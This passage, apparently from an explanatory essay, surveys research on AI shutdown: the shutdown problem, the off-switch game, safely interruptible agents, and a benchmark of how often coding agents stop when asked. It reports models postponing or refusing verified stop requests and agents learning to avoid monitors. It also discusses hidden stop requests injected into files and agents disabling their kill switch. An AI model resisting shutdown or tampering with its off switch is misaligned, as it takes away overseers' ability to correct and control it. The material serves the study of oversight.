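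A trained language model doesn't have to work this way. Its developers don't write a utility function into it, and a small change in the prompt can change what it does. But a model working on a task often behaves as if it had the goal of finishing, and the argument can apply while it does. The objection therefore makes it less certain that a model will resist being stopped, but doesn't rule it out.

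Krakovna and Kramár (2023) developed a version of the argument for trained agents. They assume that all goals that fit the agent's training equally well are equally likely, even if those goals would lead it to act very differently in new situations. They then construct new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad criticises this version too, on the grounds that models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino snake either, even if its training never covered albino snakes.

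### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that does useful work but doesn't resist being switched off. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must stop when someone presses the button, and it must not prevent or cause the press. If it builds other agents, they must obey the button too. As long as nobody has pressed the button, the agent should do its job well.

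An obvious approach is to reward the agent for stopping, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the stop button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but if it does either, it loses one point only if the task goes ahead. The table shows the agent's average score.

| Reward for stopping | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
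|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the agent gets no reward when the button is pressed, it does best by preventing the press. If it gets a reward of 20, it does best by causing one. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because the agent might deliberately cause harm to make someone press the button. The agent has no reason to interfere only when the two outcomes are worth the same to it.

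This balance is fragile because the designer has to match the reward to what the agent expects from the task. A language model has no explicit score to adjust. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

Thornley proposes a different kind of agent, which has no preference between shorter and longer runs and so has no reason to extend its own. Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in simple grid games. Thorstad objects that the approach reduces performance too much. In one example, an agent can play for two moves, or press a button that extends the game to five moves and collect more coins. An agent trained this way chooses each option about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

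### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes an agent that has reason to accept being stopped. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is, so if the person stops it, it has evidence that its action would have been bad.

Suppose the agent with the full disk is considering deleting "archive_old". It estimates a 70% chance that the folder is obsolete, in which case deleting it is worth +10 to the user, and a 30% chance that deleting it would do harm worth −20. The agent has three options:

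- **Act at once:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- **Shut itself down:** 0
- **Let the user decide:** 0.7 × 10 = 7, if the user always allows a good deletion and stops a bad one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Deferring keeps the gains and avoids the losses because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

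People make mistakes, however. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad, then:

value of deferring = 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than the 1 point from acting at once only if *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The more confident the agent is that its action is good, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate:

| Agent's estimate that the deletion is good | Act at once | Defer to a reliable user | Deferring is better if the user errs less than |
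|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct. It may see a stop as the user's mistake when the mistake is its own.

The type of human error matters too. If the user approves a share *m* of bad deletions and blocks a share *f* of good ones, deferring is worth 7 − 6*m* − 7*f*. If the user approves everything, deferring is worth 1, the same as acting at once, so careless approval alone gives the agent no reason to bypass the user. With the paid testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, deferring would still be worth 1.8 if they never blocked a good one. But if the user blocks everything, deferring is worth 0, and the agent would do better to act without asking.

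### What the off-switch game assumes

The result depends on the agent having the right aim. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three assumptions behind such games: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

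Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers define the aim badly. Suppose they tell an agent to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and leave it to find out what produces that. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist being stopped from drugging people. The agent is uncertain about how to produce satisfaction, but not about whether satisfaction is the right aim.

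The person must also be competent to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work by Milli and colleagues on people who are not perfectly rational. It reports that an agent acting on what such a person really prefers can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally.

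In the original game, the person knows how good the action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows the agent and the person to have different information. A rational agent always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less informed one. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. This matters in practice because an agent may have read hundreds of files that the user hasn't, while the user knows things that no file records.

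Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold if the agent has another way to learn what the person wants, because it might then disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from.

### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

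An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions from experience, without reasoning about its off switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes is the more important job and its operators shut it down only to keep it dry.

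Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though no one will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next. The difference is in which next step they count:

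- **Q-learning** counts the best available next step, even if the agent didn't take it. Outside the warehouse, that is carrying a box, so going outside keeps its value of about 1.
- **Sarsa** counts the step the agent actually took. If that was a forced shutdown half the time, the value falls to about 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also showed that Sarsa can be fixed by having it update its estimates using the next action the agent would have chosen for itself, even if an interruption forces a different one. The proofs require a finite number of situations, all of which the agent can keep revisiting. Interruptions must also leave enough room for exploration, so the agent has to ignore some of them early in training.

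Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models, so the proofs do not cover models trained this way. If a training run ends without reward whenever a monitor intervenes, a model could learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic guarded against a similar risk when it modified the classifier in its training environments.

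### How often current models stop when asked

Thorstad's review of earlier experiments shows that some leading models resisted shutdown in some situations, and that clearer instructions greatly reduced or removed the effect. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, published in October, provide broader evidence. Their method turns a recording of any agent's work into a test:

1. The software cuts the recording at a chosen point and gives the model everything up to there.
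2. It inserts a request to stop.
3. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask the software to check the request's digital signature, after which it gets another turn.

The signature lets the model tell an operator's order from an attacker's text. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They used each of six requests at ten points in every recording, which made 63,000 planned tests. The requests included a plain order to stop, a scheduled shutdown and a notice that the task had been cancelled.

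The table shows how often each model stopped. The figures in brackets are the shares of responses that postponed, refused or carried on with the task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0% (0.0%) | 99.7% (0.3%) | 98.0% (0.0%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% (0.0%) | 99.4% (0.4%) | 98.6% (0.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% (0.6%) | 98.8% (1.1%) | 100.0% (0.0%) |
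| Fable 5 | 97.1% (0.1%) | 93.9% (0.0%) | 99.9% (0.0%) |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% (0.3%) | 94.1% (3.9%) | 93.1% (1.8%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% (0.9%) | 73.9% (11.7%) | 89.9% (6.1%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% (3.6%) | 71.5% (8.5%) | 97.4% (1.7%) |

The remaining responses contained neither a valid stop nor further work, for example because they were empty or badly formatted. Biyani and colleagues don't count these as non-compliance, but an operator couldn't rely on them to stop an agent. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, but about 6% of its responses there did not register a stop.

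On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because the model had not yet submitted a finished fix. Some of the non-compliance was harmless confusion. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a labelled reason, the agent accepted the order but used the command for postponing it.

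The results give some support to the argument from goals. In about a quarter of the labelled non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent put the task ahead of the request. Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets when the request cancelled the task, which left nothing to finish. But the requests also differed in other ways, and in about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench the agent gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious.

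Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures. On Terminal-Bench, the stop rate fell from 93.9% with signatures to 77.0% without them for Fable 5, and from 94.1% to 70.9% for Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 71.5% to 93.3%, because many of its failures with signatures were replies without a valid decision. The stop rate is the fairest comparison because the published non-compliance figures count such replies only in the runs without signatures.

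A model that obeys every stop request is also easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid unsigned stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. An attacker could use such a request to halt an agent while a database is offline.

These tests cover only software work, and they measure only how the agent responds once a request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two judge models rated the benchmark recordings as very likely to be evaluations, although they rated the SWE-chat recordings as about as realistic as genuine use.

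### Cooperative and enforced stops

In *ShutdownMod*, the model's decision to stop is only text, which Biyani and colleagues note doesn't establish that the process has ended. Their tests measure a cooperative stop, which works only if the model complies with the request. An enforced stop, such as ending the agent's process from outside, works whatever the model writes.

A cooperative stop depends on the model's behaviour, just as self-critique does, so its reliability can change with the model, the task and the wording. If the stop is enforced instead, its reliability is an engineering question of whether the switch reaches every process, credential and pending request.

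An agent's cooperation can still help with a controlled stop. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an agent with notice of a scheduled interruption should prepare its work beforehand, though they think this may require a completely different solution from the one they propose. An operator could ask an agent to finish its current change and stop, then end the process if the agent is still running after a minute.

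Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a more capable system might find a way around the restrictions. Developers can't yet confirm that a model has no incentive to resist, so they also need enforced stops in the meantime. They need to prevent the agent from tampering with its kill switch, too. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs the switch could disable it, so stopping the agent would still depend on its cooperation.
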